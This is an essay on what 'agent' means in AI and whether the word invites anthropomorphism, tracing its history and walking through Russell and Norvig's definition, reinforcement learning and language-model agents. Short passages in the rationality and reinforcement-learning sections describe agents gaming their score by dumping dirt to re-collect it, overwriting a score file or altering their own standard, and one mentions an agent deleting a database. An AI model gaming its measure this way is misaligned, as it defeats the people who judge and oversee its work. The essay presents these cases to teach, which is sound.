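# The word "agent" in AI: the perceive-and-act definition and the charge of anthropomorphism

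## What "agent" means and how the word entered AI

In artificial intelligence, an "agent" is anything that can be viewed as using sensors to perceive its environment and actuators (parts such as motors or hands) to act on it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave this definition in their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and students still learn it. The first edition said "effectors" where later editions say "actuators". People and robots satisfy the definition, and on the most natural reading a thermostat does too, since it has a temperature sensor and a switch, though it has no mind. In ordinary speech, an agent is often a person who forms a purpose, acts on it and can answer for the result.

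Critics argue that people read the richer meaning of "agent" into the technical one. Someone who hears that a company has released an "AI agent" may picture an individual with purposes of its own. A researcher may model a future AI system as a rational agent, one that picks the actions it can expect to score best on a given standard, and then assume drives and intentions that are not in the model. How much of this criticism is right depends on which of the word's several English senses a speaker has in mind.

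### Four senses of the word

The word "agent" was ambiguous centuries before computing. Merriam-Webster traces it to the Latin *agere*, to drive cattle and, more generally, to do. In Medieval Latin, the derived noun already meant both something that produces an effect and a person with authority to act for someone else.

Chemists still use "agent" to mean something that causes an effect. An oxidizing agent takes electrons from another substance, and the whitening agent in a detergent is bleach. Nobody thinks bleach has intentions, so the word alone need not suggest a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry points out that agency in this very broad sense is nearly everywhere, since any two things that affect each other can count as acting on each other.

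In law, an agent is a representative. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) describes a consensual relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, may act on the principal's behalf and alter the principal's legal position. The principal keeps a right of control, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. In an example from DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, a collector who consigns a painting to an auction house is the principal and the house is the agent. DeMott also cites *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a successful California ballot measure were not agents of the state because they owed it no duty of loyalty and were not under its control.

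Economists loosened the legal definition. In a 1976 paper on the theory of the firm, Michael Jensen and William Meckling required only that one party engage another to perform a service and delegate some decisions, as shareholders do with a manager. DeMott observes that economists now apply the label to many relationships in which one party's conduct affects another's interests, whether or not one legally represents the other. DeMott and Tan caution that the legal definition does not necessarily fit the "instrumentalities" that people in commerce and other academic fields call agents. A program that books flights is therefore not a legal agent just because its maker sells it as one.

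Philosophers usually understand agency in terms of intentional action. Suppose you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. You didn't mean to alert anyone, but alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under another description, turning on the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this standard conception of action to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Davidson's work also supplied the standard theory of intentional action, which holds that an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause the movement in the right way. If a thermostat has no such states, as most people would say, then on this theory it performs no intentional actions.

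The link between agency and mind is disputed. Some philosophers argue that simple organisms act without representing anything, and one can accept the standard theory as an account of intentional agency while allowing for more basic kinds. The computer scientist John Sowa's definition in *Agents* has a different difficulty, which is that it is circular. Sowa defines an agent as an animate entity that can do something on purpose, and a purpose as an intention of some agent. He accepts the circularity, arguing that a theory can define its most basic terms only through one another.

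In AI, an agent is a system that senses and acts, and a thermostat is the minimal case. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) traced the definitions then current in computing to two everyday uses of the word, one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission. Anyone who acts for another also acts, so they treated acting as the basic idea. The two uses differ on control, however. Researchers who build software agents tend to list autonomy as the first requirement, whereas a court deciding whether someone is an agent looks for another person's right to control them.

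### From the soft robot to the software agent

The usual account of the term's origin comes from a 1984 *Scientific American* article by Alan Kay, one of the designers of the modern graphical interface. Kay credited the idea to John McCarthy in the mid-1950s and the term to Oliver Selfridge a few years later, and placed both men at MIT. They had in mind a program that could take a goal, work out the necessary computer operations, and ask for advice in human terms when it got stuck. Kay called it a "soft robot" that lives inside the computer's world. The dates may be wrong, since this is one man's account from some twenty-five years later. If Kay was right, the computing agent began as a delegate that would take a goal from a person and handle the details.

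Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, suggests that AI researchers probably borrowed the word from neighbouring fields such as physics and biology, and identifies a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger as the first indexed publication to contain it. The two histories differ on the source of the word, but their dates are compatible, since Selfridge could have used it in conversation long before it appeared in an indexed publication.

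The 1973 paper introduced the actor model, which organises computation as many independent units that keep their own internal state and work by sending one another messages. In a line that Bent quotes, Hewitt and colleagues called such a unit "an active agent" that follows a script and plays its role on cue. The image is theatrical and so, in a sense, human, but speaking a line on cue is nothing like deliberating, and the unit contributes a fixed response to a message.

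Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the MIT AI laboratory, went further and made mindlessness part of the definition. According to Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky and Seymour Papert had been trying to get a robot to see and found that no single method worked well alone. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape without knowing which objects were likely to be there. They concluded that intelligence comes from many specialised processes working together. By 1977, in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Minsky was calling these processes "agents", each of them very simple. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposes to build a mind from little parts, "each mindless by itself".

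The agents in Minsky's The Society of Mind must be mindless, because if the parts of a mind were themselves little persons, one would have to explain their minds too, and so on without end. The book's glossary calls the idea of such an inner person, or homunculus, "unproductive and paradoxical". With the same aim, Minsky defines a goal as a description of a final state, held inside a mechanism whose actions tend to bring the present state closer to it. He concedes that this may seem too impersonal, since it leaves out the elation of success and the frustration of failure, but says it has the advantage of letting one discuss a goal without referring to a person who has it.

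One of the most influential uses of "agent" in AI was therefore an attempt to get rid of the little person, which counts against the view that the word entered the field as a careless comparison with people. But some of Minsky's terms suggest people more than the definitions do. His glossary includes agents called "censors", which inhibit other agents, and "demons", which watch for a condition and intervene when it occurs. He also warns there of a "single-agent fallacy", where "agent" plainly means a unified self, which his agents are not.

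According to *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey that became a standard reference, mainstream AI researchers paid little attention to building agents until the mid to late 1980s. Interest then grew fast, and the consultancy Ovum forecast an agent industry worth some $3.5 billion by 2000. In its July 1994 issue, *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, ran articles on agents that would reduce information overload, agents in collaborative design and agents that children could program, together with a conversation with Minsky. Much of this work returned to the idea of an agent as a delegate, as in Kay's story. *Intelligent agents* opens with an imagined digital assistant that sorts a user's email, notices that a conference has accepted the user's paper, and starts looking into travel without being told to.

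As the word became popular, people complained about how it was used. In *Other Points of View*, a mid-1990s text, Michael Coen thought that even researchers were perhaps abusing the label. His example was a project once called an expert system (a program that applies a specialist's rules) that reappeared at a 1994 symposium on software agents. Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions and found no general agreement. One required action in the real world, which rules out software altogether, and another required programs that hold dialogues and negotiate. The mailing list for software agents had a page of frequently asked questions whose author declined to give an authoritative definition.

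### Weak and strong agency

Wooldridge and Jennings reported Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers in just the way that "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They thought agreement on terminology hardly mattered if people were building useful things, but they worried that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to misuse and likely to confuse researchers. To prevent this, they distinguished two usages of the word.

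The weak notion, which they considered relatively uncontentious, applies to a computer system with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
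- **Pro-activeness:** it also takes the initiative, in the sense of showing goal-directed behaviour.

A background process on an ordinary computer can meet all four conditions of the weak notion. One example in the survey is the "softbot", whose environment is a file system. Its effectors are commands that move or compress files, and its sensors are commands that list them. The weak notion is still much narrower than the textbook definition, since it excludes a thermostat, which senses and acts but has no language for communicating with other agents.

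For a strong agent, Wooldridge and Jennings add that the system is "either conceptualised or implemented using concepts that are more usually applied to humans", such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A program can meet this condition in two ways. Its code might include a data structure labelled "beliefs" that the rest of the program consults before each action, so the mental concept corresponds to something in the machine. Or the code might contain nothing of the kind, but an engineer might find it convenient to think of the program as believing things. Two engineers could therefore agree on everything in a program's code and still disagree about whether it is a strong agent.

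Wooldridge and Jennings argued that describing agents with mental concepts was not "just pointless anthropomorphism", because such concepts can be a practical way to describe complex systems. Their stronger notion of agency also included agents given human-like attributes through cartoon icons or animated faces. Both a face and a data structure labelled "beliefs" may remind a user of a person, but they have very little else in common from an engineer's point of view.

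Teaching material also described the weak notion in human terms. In his lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge tells students to think of weak agents as human-like "assistants" or "drones" with limited abilities, which can take a little initiative, as a secretary would. He calls this a useful metaphor. Students could therefore learn to picture agents as office workers, even though the weak notion is uncontentious and doesn't require a mind.

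### What anthropomorphism is, and two questions about it

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. It is a mistake only when the thing lacks those characteristics, and people who make the charge often ignore this condition.

Some anthropomorphic talk is only a figure of speech. Franklin and Graesser write that a payroll program runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. They do not mean this literally, and could instead describe processes starting and stopping. In other cases, the speaker sincerely believes the attribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pervasive human tendency to explain behaviour by mental states, even the behaviour of animated objects, and cites a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. A sincere attribution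 can be true or false. An owner who says that the dog wants to go out is ascribing a desire to a non-human, and is very likely right. An attribution is false when the thing lacks the characteristic, as when someone believes that a thermostat minds the cold.

The categories can be hard to apply to a real sentence. Franklin and Graesser quote Apple researchers who built a programming system for children and defined agents as persistent software with "their own ideas about how to accomplish tasks". This could be a loose way of saying that the software keeps running and follows its own procedure, or it could mean that the software literally has ideas. Whether the literal claim is true depends on what it takes to have an idea. Most defenders of the standard theory of action hold that a system has a mental state only if it has the right internal states with the right content, while instrumentalists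 hold that a mental description is appropriate when it predicts the system's behaviour well. The same sentence can therefore be false on the first view and acceptable on the second, and a critic who calls it anthropomorphic still has to show that the software lacks ideas.

Calling a thermostat an agent in the textbook sense attributes nothing false to it, because it does sense and act in the minimal way the definition allows. Any error comes later, in what someone infers from the label, and two quite different people might make that inference.

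A listener who has never seen the definition may hear "agent" where an engineer might have said "program", and come to expect the software to have intentions, or blame it when something goes wrong. Psychologists can test whether this happens by describing the same system to different groups, changing only the wording, and comparing the answers.

The other is a researcher who knows the definition but can still be misled by the model, which may represent a sprawling software system as a single unit pursuing one fixed standard. Predictions about self-preservation or ambition based on that model hold only if real systems resemble it. Experiments on wording have little bearing on this risk, because replacing "agent" with "controller" throughout a proof would leave the theorems and any unrealistic premise unchanged. A sound model can also have a name that misleads the public. Retiring the word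 and retiring the model are therefore separate proposals that need separate evidence.

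## The perceive-and-act definition, step by step

Readers need to know what the textbook definition commits its users to before they can judge either proposal. More than 1,500 universities were using Russell and Norvig's textbook in 2023, according to its Wikipedia article. The definition is one sentence long, but the chapter around it adds a way to describe an agent's behaviour, a standard for judging it and several designs for producing it. None of this requires the agent to have a mind, although the chapter's language sometimes suggests that it has one.

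### From sensors to the agent function

*Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, one reader's notes on the fourth edition, describes the environment as the part of the universe whose state the designer cares about, because it affects what the agent perceives and the agent's actions affect it. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the environment is the floor and its dirt.

Russell and Norvig's examples of sensors include eyes, ears, cameras and infrared range finders, and their examples of actuators include hands, vocal tracts and motors. A program can receive keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it can act by writing files, sending packets or changing what is on a screen. "Perceiving" therefore means only receiving input, so a temperature reading counts whether or not anything feels the heat. The words "can be viewed as" loosen the definition further, which matters for borderline cases such as a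 pocket calculator.

A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything they have delivered so far. An agent's action can depend on the whole sequence and on knowledge the designer built in, but not on anything the sensors have never picked up.

Suppose someone writes down, for every percept sequence an agent could receive, the action it would take next. That list is the agent function. Lecture slides that Andrea Roli adapted from the book write it as

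f: P* → A

where P is the set of possible percepts, P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A is the set of actions. In principle, an experimenter could work out the function without opening the machine, by feeding in every sequence and recording each response. If the agent randomises, the experimenter would have to repeat each sequence many times to estimate how often each action follows.

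The agent program is the code or mechanism that produces this behaviour when it runs on a physical device. It receives only the current percept, because the sensors provide nothing else. If the right action depends on something that happened earlier, the program must have stored it. Quite different programs can implement the same agent function.

### The two-square vacuum world

Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world with two squares, A on the left and B on the right. Its sensors report which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts: [A, Clean], [A, Dirty], [B, Clean] and [B, Dirty]. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple program for it has three lines:

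- If the current square is dirty, suck.
- Otherwise, if the square is A, move right.
- Otherwise, if the square is B, move left.

A table with a row for every percept sequence could produce the same behaviour. The row for [A, Clean] would contain "Right", the row for [A, Clean] followed by [A, Dirty] would contain "Suck", and so on. There are 4 sequences of one percept, 16 of two and 64 of three. A table for sequences of up to ten percepts would need 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 rows. The three-line program doesn't need these rows because it uses only the latest percept.

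The machine would use very few of those rows. If clean squares stay clean and the suction always works, there are only eight starting situations (two positions for the machine and four arrangements of dirt), and under the rule each leads to a single sequence of percepts. The machine could therefore reach only eight of the 1,048,576 rows that are exactly ten percepts long. The agent function still specifies a response for the rest, including those in which a clean square becomes dirty.

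The table is impossible to build for a more realistic task. Russell and Norvig consider an automated taxi with one camera that delivers roughly 27 megabytes a second. The number of rows needed for an hour's driving would have more than 200 billion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Russell and Norvig see the central challenge for AI as getting rational behaviour from a "smallish program" instead of a vast table.

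In the vacuum world, both the table and the three-line program are feasible. An observer who saw only percepts and actions could not tell them apart, because they have the same agent function.

### Scoring the rule

Judging the rule requires a performance measure, which scores the sequence of environment states an agent brings about. Russell and Norvig give the machine one point per clean square at each of 1,000 steps. They assume that the layout is known in advance but the starting square and the location of the dirt are not. They also assume that clean squares stay clean, sucking always works and the sensors are never wrong. They don't say whether to count the clean squares before or after each action, and the figures here count them after.

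Suppose the machine starts in A with both squares dirty. At step 1 it cleans A and scores 1. At step 2 it moves right and scores 1 again, since B is still dirty. At step 3 it cleans B and scores 2, as it does at every later step through the thousandth. The total is 1 + 1 + (998 × 2) = 1,998 points. If clean squares were counted before each action instead of after, the total would be 1,996.

No other agent could score higher. From that start, no agent can have one clean square before the end of step 1 or two before the end of step 3, because the machine has to suck, move and suck again. From every other start, the rule also cleans the floor as early as possible. It therefore gets the highest possible score from each start, and so the highest possible average, however likely each arrangement of dirt is. Russell and Norvig assert this result and leave the proof as an exercise.

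The rule has a flaw, however. A clean square always triggers a move, so once both squares are clean, the machine moves back and forth between them forever. The original measure doesn't penalise this, but suppose the designer now deducts one point per move. From the same start, the machine moves at step 2 and at every step from 4 to 1,000, which makes 998 moves, and its score falls to 1,998 − 998 = 1,000.

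A better program would record which squares it has cleaned or found clean, and do nothing once it has recorded both. Starting in A with both squares dirty, it moves only once and scores 1,997. Starting in B gives the same figures with the squares swapped.

| Dirty at the start (machine in A) | Three-line rule, moves free | Three-line rule, one point per move | Program with a record, one point per move |
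|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,998 | 1,000 | 1,997 |
| B only | 1,999 | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| A only | 2,000 | 1,001 | 1,999 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |

*CPSC 3750*, a University of Lethbridge assignment with worked solutions, sets the same problem and answers that an agent which responds only to its current percept cannot avoid oscillating. That is slightly too strong, because a rule could move right from a clean A but stay put in a clean B. Starting in A, it would do as well as the program with a record, but starting in B, it would leave any dirt in A for all 1,000 steps. No rule without memory matches the record-keeping program from both squares. The solutions add that if the sensors covered both squares at once, the machine could do without memory, since a single percept would show when nothing was left to do.

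### What "rational" means here

A rational agent's actions maximise the expected value of its performance measure, given its percept sequence so far and any built-in knowledge. The expected value is the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose that each move deducts a point and the machine finds A clean at step 1. If it goes to B and finds dirt, it can clean B at step 2 and collect an extra point at each of the remaining 999 steps. If p is the probability that B is dirty, the expected gain from going is 999p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 1/999, or about 0.1%. Even in the same room, it would be rational for a machine whose built-in estimate is 50% to go and for one whose well-founded estimate is 0.01% to stay. The time also matters, because by step 999 the trip could gain at most one point, which would only offset the deduction.

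An action can be rational in this sense and still turn out badly. Russell and Norvig imagine crossing an empty Paris street to greet a friend and being flattened by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was rational because nothing the pedestrian had perceived gave any reason to expect the door. Crossing a busy road without looking is irrational, even if the pedestrian's percepts contain no oncoming truck, because looking first was an available action that would have improved the expected result.

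The textbook sense of "rational" doesn't require an agent to have reasons and think them through, as the everyday sense does. The three-line rule contains no probabilities and compares no options, yet it is rational when moves carry no penalty. If the designer starts penalizing moves, the same program stops being rational. Rationality in this sense depends on the agent's behaviour, the standard used to judge it and the situation.

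### Why success depends on the environment

A standard that seems natural can reward the wrong behaviour. Russell and Norvig point out that if a vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, a rational agent could maximise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. In the first edition of their textbook, a clever agent brings in a fresh load of dirt each morning to raise its score.

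The effect can be large, even in the two-square world. Suppose the machine can also dump one load of dirt on its current square, and it gets a point for every load it sucks up. If both squares start dirty, the three-line rule earns 2 points in 1,000 steps, while a machine that stays in A and alternates between sucking and dumping earns 500. Under the clean-square measure, the three-line rule earns 1,998 points. The machine that dumps dirt still earns 500, because A is clean only half the time and B is never clean.

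Russell and Norvig advise basing the measure on what one wants in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave. Picking up dirt usually means a floor is getting cleaner, but a system that maximises the amount of dirt it picks up may not make the floor any cleaner. The lecture notes *Agents*, which follow the fourth edition, connect this problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire.

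A second reason to score the environment is that an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could be perfectly rational just by deluding itself. People do something like this when they fail to get a prize and decide they never wanted it. The first edition therefore requires an objective measure "imposed by some authority", meaning that outside observers decide what success is, regardless of whether the machine is, or could be, satisfied.

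Even a sensible measure leaves some choices open. An agent that cleans moderately well all day and one that cleans fast but stops for long periods may achieve the same average cleanliness. If the designer prefers one of them, the measure has to include that preference.

### Specifying the task and choosing a design

Before designing an agent, Russell and Norvig specify its task under four headings, which they abbreviate to PEAS: performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. For the automated taxi, the performance measure covers safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit. Some of these aims conflict. A faster trip may be less safe, for example, so the designer has to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. The environment includes roads, other traffic, pedestrians and customers. The actuators are the steering, accelerator, brake, signal, horn and display, and the sensors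 include cameras, sonar, a speedometer and GPS.

The specification also shows what kind of program could do the job. The program may need memory if a sensor covers only part of the environment, as in the vacuum world, and it may need to weigh probabilities if actions have uncertain results. Russell and Norvig describe four basic designs and a way to make any of them learn.

A **simple reflex agent** responds to the current percept alone. The three-line vacuum program is one, and so is a taxi program that brakes whenever the camera shows brake lights ahead. Such an agent needs little computation but fails easily. A single image of some older cars doesn't show whether a red light is a brake light or an ordinary tail light, so the taxi might brake constantly or never. A vacuum cleaner that loses its location sensor has a similar problem. If it always moves left from a clean square, it gets stuck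 whenever it starts in A. If it chooses its direction by coin toss instead, it reaches the other square in two steps on average.

A **model-based reflex agent** stores information about parts of the world that its sensors don't currently show. The taxi could keep the previous camera frame and check whether two red lights have just come on together. To keep this information up to date, the program needs a model of how the world changes, both on its own and in response to the agent's actions. A condensed version of the fourth-edition chapter adds a sensor model, which relates the state of the world to the percepts it produces. The vacuum program with a record is a very small example, whose model includes only the facts that a clean square stays clean and that sucking makes a dirty one clean.

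A **goal-based agent** also contains a description of a desirable situation, such as being at the passenger's destination, and uses its model to find actions that lead there. At a junction, no rule of the form "if you see this, turn left" works for every trip. The operator of a goal-based agent can change the destination without rewriting the rules. If it starts to rain, the program can update its estimate of how well the brakes work, which changes every decision that relies on that estimate.

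A goal divides outcomes only into those that achieve it and those that don't. A **utility-based agent** assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. It can therefore prefer the quicker of two routes, trade speed against safety, or give up an unlikely prize for a likelier one. The utility function is an internal version of the designer's performance measure. If the two differ, the agent can achieve high utility and still do badly on the performance measure.

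A **learning agent** adds components that can improve any of these designs. The part that chooses actions is called the "performance element". A critic compares results with a fixed standard, a learning element uses the critic's feedback to change the performance element, and a problem generator proposes experiments that may lead to better performance later. In Russell and Norvig's example, the taxi makes a sudden left turn across three lanes, the critic detects other drivers swearing, and the learning element adds a rule against the manoeuvre. The agent must not be able to change the standard, because it could then adjust the standard to suit its behaviour.

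Russell and Norvig also define autonomy in terms of learning. They say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts, whereas Wooldridge and Jennings meant freedom from direct intervention. Russell and Norvig's example is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. It acts without direct intervention, but its behaviour depends on an assumption that evolution built in and that experience doesn't correct.

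The chapter's diagrams describe these mechanisms in the first person. In Roli's slides, the box where a reflex agent selects an action is labelled "What action I should do now", and a box in the utility-based design is labelled "How happy I will be in such a state". Russell and Norvig joke that economists and computer scientists say "utility" because "happy" does not sound very scientific. These labels are a fair example for critics who worry about what students absorb. But the "happy" box stands for a calculation that returns a number, and the design would work the same way if the box were labelled "score of predicted state".

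### What the definition leaves out

The definition does not mention consciousness. The agent function maps percepts to actions and has no term for any experience the system might have.

The definition does not require beliefs or intentions either. Some of the designs store information about the world, which one might reasonably call a belief, or a sequence of future actions, which one might call an intention. But the three-line vacuum program is as much an agent as the taxi, even though it stores no information and does no planning.

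An agent also doesn't need goals of its own. The first edition listed "goals" in its task specification, but explained in a footnote that the agent need not represent them, since they only describe the measure by which others will judge the design. The fourth edition goes further and denies that machines have any desires or preferences of their own, in a passage reproduced in the course notes *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*. The standard of success comes, "initially at least", from the people who design or use the machine, and the agent may do the right thing without knowing why.

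The claim about machines in that passage doesn't follow from the definition. People are also agents in the textbook sense, and they have desires. The definition doesn't specify whether an agent has desires, so anyone who concludes that a system has them, or that it lacks them, needs evidence other than the label "agent".

Other textbooks bring in mental vocabulary sooner. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes an agent as having a "belief state" that can record beliefs about its surroundings and its current aims and intentions. Poole and Mackworth say that the reason to design an agent is to "instill preferences in it". But they note that an agent need not know its preferences explicitly, and that treating something as purposive is a modelling assumption that may or may not be appropriate. They add that the preferences are often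 the designer's, but that an agent can sometimes acquire goals while it is running. The fourth edition's "initially at least" also allows for this possibility, and neither book's definition settles whether such goals would be the system's own.

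## How AI uses the definition, from reinforcement learning to language-model agents

AI researchers keep such an undemanding definition because it lets them describe very different systems in the same terms. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, apply it to thermostats, robots, programs that work entirely inside a computer, and even society as a whole. They also include a diagnostic advising system that depends on people for its perceptions and actions. For example, a nurse might type in the symptoms and a doctor act on the advice. A chess program also fits the definition, with board positions as its percepts and moves as its actions.

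The definition also separates a task from the mechanism that performs it. Once a designer has specified the sensors, actuators, environment and performance measure, one team can write rules by hand and another can train a neural network for the same task. A tester can compare the two programs by their behavior, without deciding whether either has beliefs. Any real test, however, covers only a tiny share of the possible percept sequences.

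The designer can also choose which things to model as having goals. In Poole and Mackworth's example, a designer might model a drug-sniffing dog as having goals but treat other dogs as part of the environment, without denying that those dogs want things.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. In the standard account, time proceeds in steps. At step t, the agent receives a description of the current state, Sₜ, or an observation of part of it, and outputs an action, Aₜ. The environment then produces a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. A training algorithm adjusts the rule for choosing actions so as to increase the expected value of the return:

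Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 point at the third step, the return is 0.9² = 0.81. The return serves as Russell and Norvig's performance measure, but the rewards that make it up arrive one at a time, and the algorithm can learn from each one. The mathematics does not require the program to enjoy a reward. After training, the designer can usually switch the reward off and leave the finished rule running.

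Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the boundary between an agent and its environment in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018). Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. A robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware usually belong to the environment, because the control program can send a signal to a motor but cannot guarantee that the wheel will turn. The same rule applies to animals, so their muscles, skeleton and sense organs are also outside the agent.

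Russell and Norvig count the sensors and actuators as part of the agent. In their textbook, the agent in a robot vacuum cleaner is the whole machine, while in the other textbook it is roughly the control program.

Sutton and Barto also place the reward outside the agent, even if a chip inside the robot computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still have full information about how the reward works. A real machine can break this rule. A program that can write to the file holding its score can raise the score without doing the task, which is a more direct shortcut than dumping dirt and sucking it up again.

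Engineers have some freedom in drawing the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that they can count a pre-processing step as part of either. The choice affects the value function, which gives the expected return from each state.

Suppose a robot decides once whether to move forward. A filter turns two camera images, which occur equally often, into the same signal, "clear". Moving earns 10 points after one image and 4 after the other. The same machine can be described in two ways. If the filter is part of the agent, the states are the images, and moving is worth 10 in one state and 4 in the other. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent receives only "clear", and moving is worth 7 on average.

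Jiang shows that the same theoretical analysis can give different performance guarantees for equivalent formulations, and analyzes one common algorithm in a way that avoids this. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations could shift as an agent comes to control and understand its environment better.

The "agent" in a reinforcement-learning paper may therefore be part of a machine rather than a self-contained individual, and its boundary depends on the analysis.

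### Finding the agent in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running tools, and receives their results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that these agents consist of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

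Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The scaffolding sends the model a text containing the request and a list of tools. The model outputs a command to run the tests. The scaffolding runs it, adds the results to the text and sends the longer text back. The model might then output a command to open a file, then an edit, then another test run. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the scaffolding reaches a limit on steps or cost.

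| Textbook scheme | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Sensors | The channels that bring in messages and tool results |
| Percepts | The programmer's request, file contents, test results, error messages |
| Actuators | Tools that edit files, run commands or send messages |
| Environment | The code, the computer, any websites within reach, and the programmer |
| Performance measure | The developer's or user's standard, such as whether the bug is gone |

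The definition fits language-model agents well, with a few oddities. Opening a file is an action, but its purpose is to obtain a percept. The model usually retains nothing between calls, so the growing text serves as its memory, and the scaffolding may shorten that text when it gets too long. The scaffolding must also supply most of the agent's senses. *Agentic AI*, from oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, notes that such agents have no built-in access to sensor readings.

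A tool call is only a command, and it may fail. In *Agents and Environments*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, a program orders 12 rolls of paper at $2.10. The order may fail because the message doesn't arrive, the shop has run out or the price has changed. Similarly, a coding agent that outputs a command to delete a file has not yet deleted it.

It is less clear which part of this is the agent. One could say the agent is the model alone, and the tools and scaffolding are part of its environment. This fits Sutton and Barto's rule, since the model can output text but cannot make a tool work. It is also convenient for a developer who wants to compare two models in the same scaffolding.

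NIST instead treats the model, scaffolding and tools as one system. Its request for information concerns systems that can affect "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside themselves. The whole system is a better unit for a security test, because the damage a model can do depends heavily on its tools.

A third possibility is that each running session is an agent. If two programmers start the same product at the same time, both sessions use the same model and tools, but each has its own transcript. The sessions therefore take different actions, and one may overwrite the other's files. By the textbook's logic, they seem to be two agents running one program, as two identical vacuum cleaners would be. NIST's definition doesn't settle which possibility is right.

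The choice matters in practice when someone reports that "the agent" deleted a database. Ending the session may be enough if a misleading line in its transcript caused the deletion, but if the cause was a tendency of the model, every other session has the same problem. A product name makes this difference easy to miss because it suggests a single individual with one memory and one character.

### Official and company definitions

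Most current definitions require more than perceiving and acting. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC, in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), define an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and "takes actions to achieve its goals". The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026), uses the corrected text of December 2025 and has the same wording. A draft amendment on generative AI that ISO/IEC circulated in 2025 defines "large language model" and "prompt" but does not redefine "agent".

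*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a March 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes agents as perceiving and acting "with a degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals. The post summarises the OECD's survey of existing definitions, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), and has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the organisation's official view.

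NIST's January 2026 request mentions planning and autonomous action but not perceiving. NIST's newest wording, from October 2026, is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, written with NSA and CISA. It describes "super intelligence" agents as receiving information and acting autonomously "in service of a specified goal".

Bent quotes two company definitions from 2024. Anthropic described agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, counted any system in which a language model decides an application's control flow, meaning which step the program runs next. Both definitions would exclude a robot vacuum cleaner or a conventional chess program.

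| Definition | Perceiving | Goals | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC, 2022 | Yes | "its goals" | "automated" |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not mentioned | Tasks | Model directs its own processes |
| LangChain, 2024 | Not mentioned | No | Model decides the control flow |
| NIST, January 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "autonomous actions" |
| OECD's policy site, March 2026 | Yes | "specific goals" | "a degree of autonomy" |
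| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Receives information | "a specified goal" | Acts "autonomously" |

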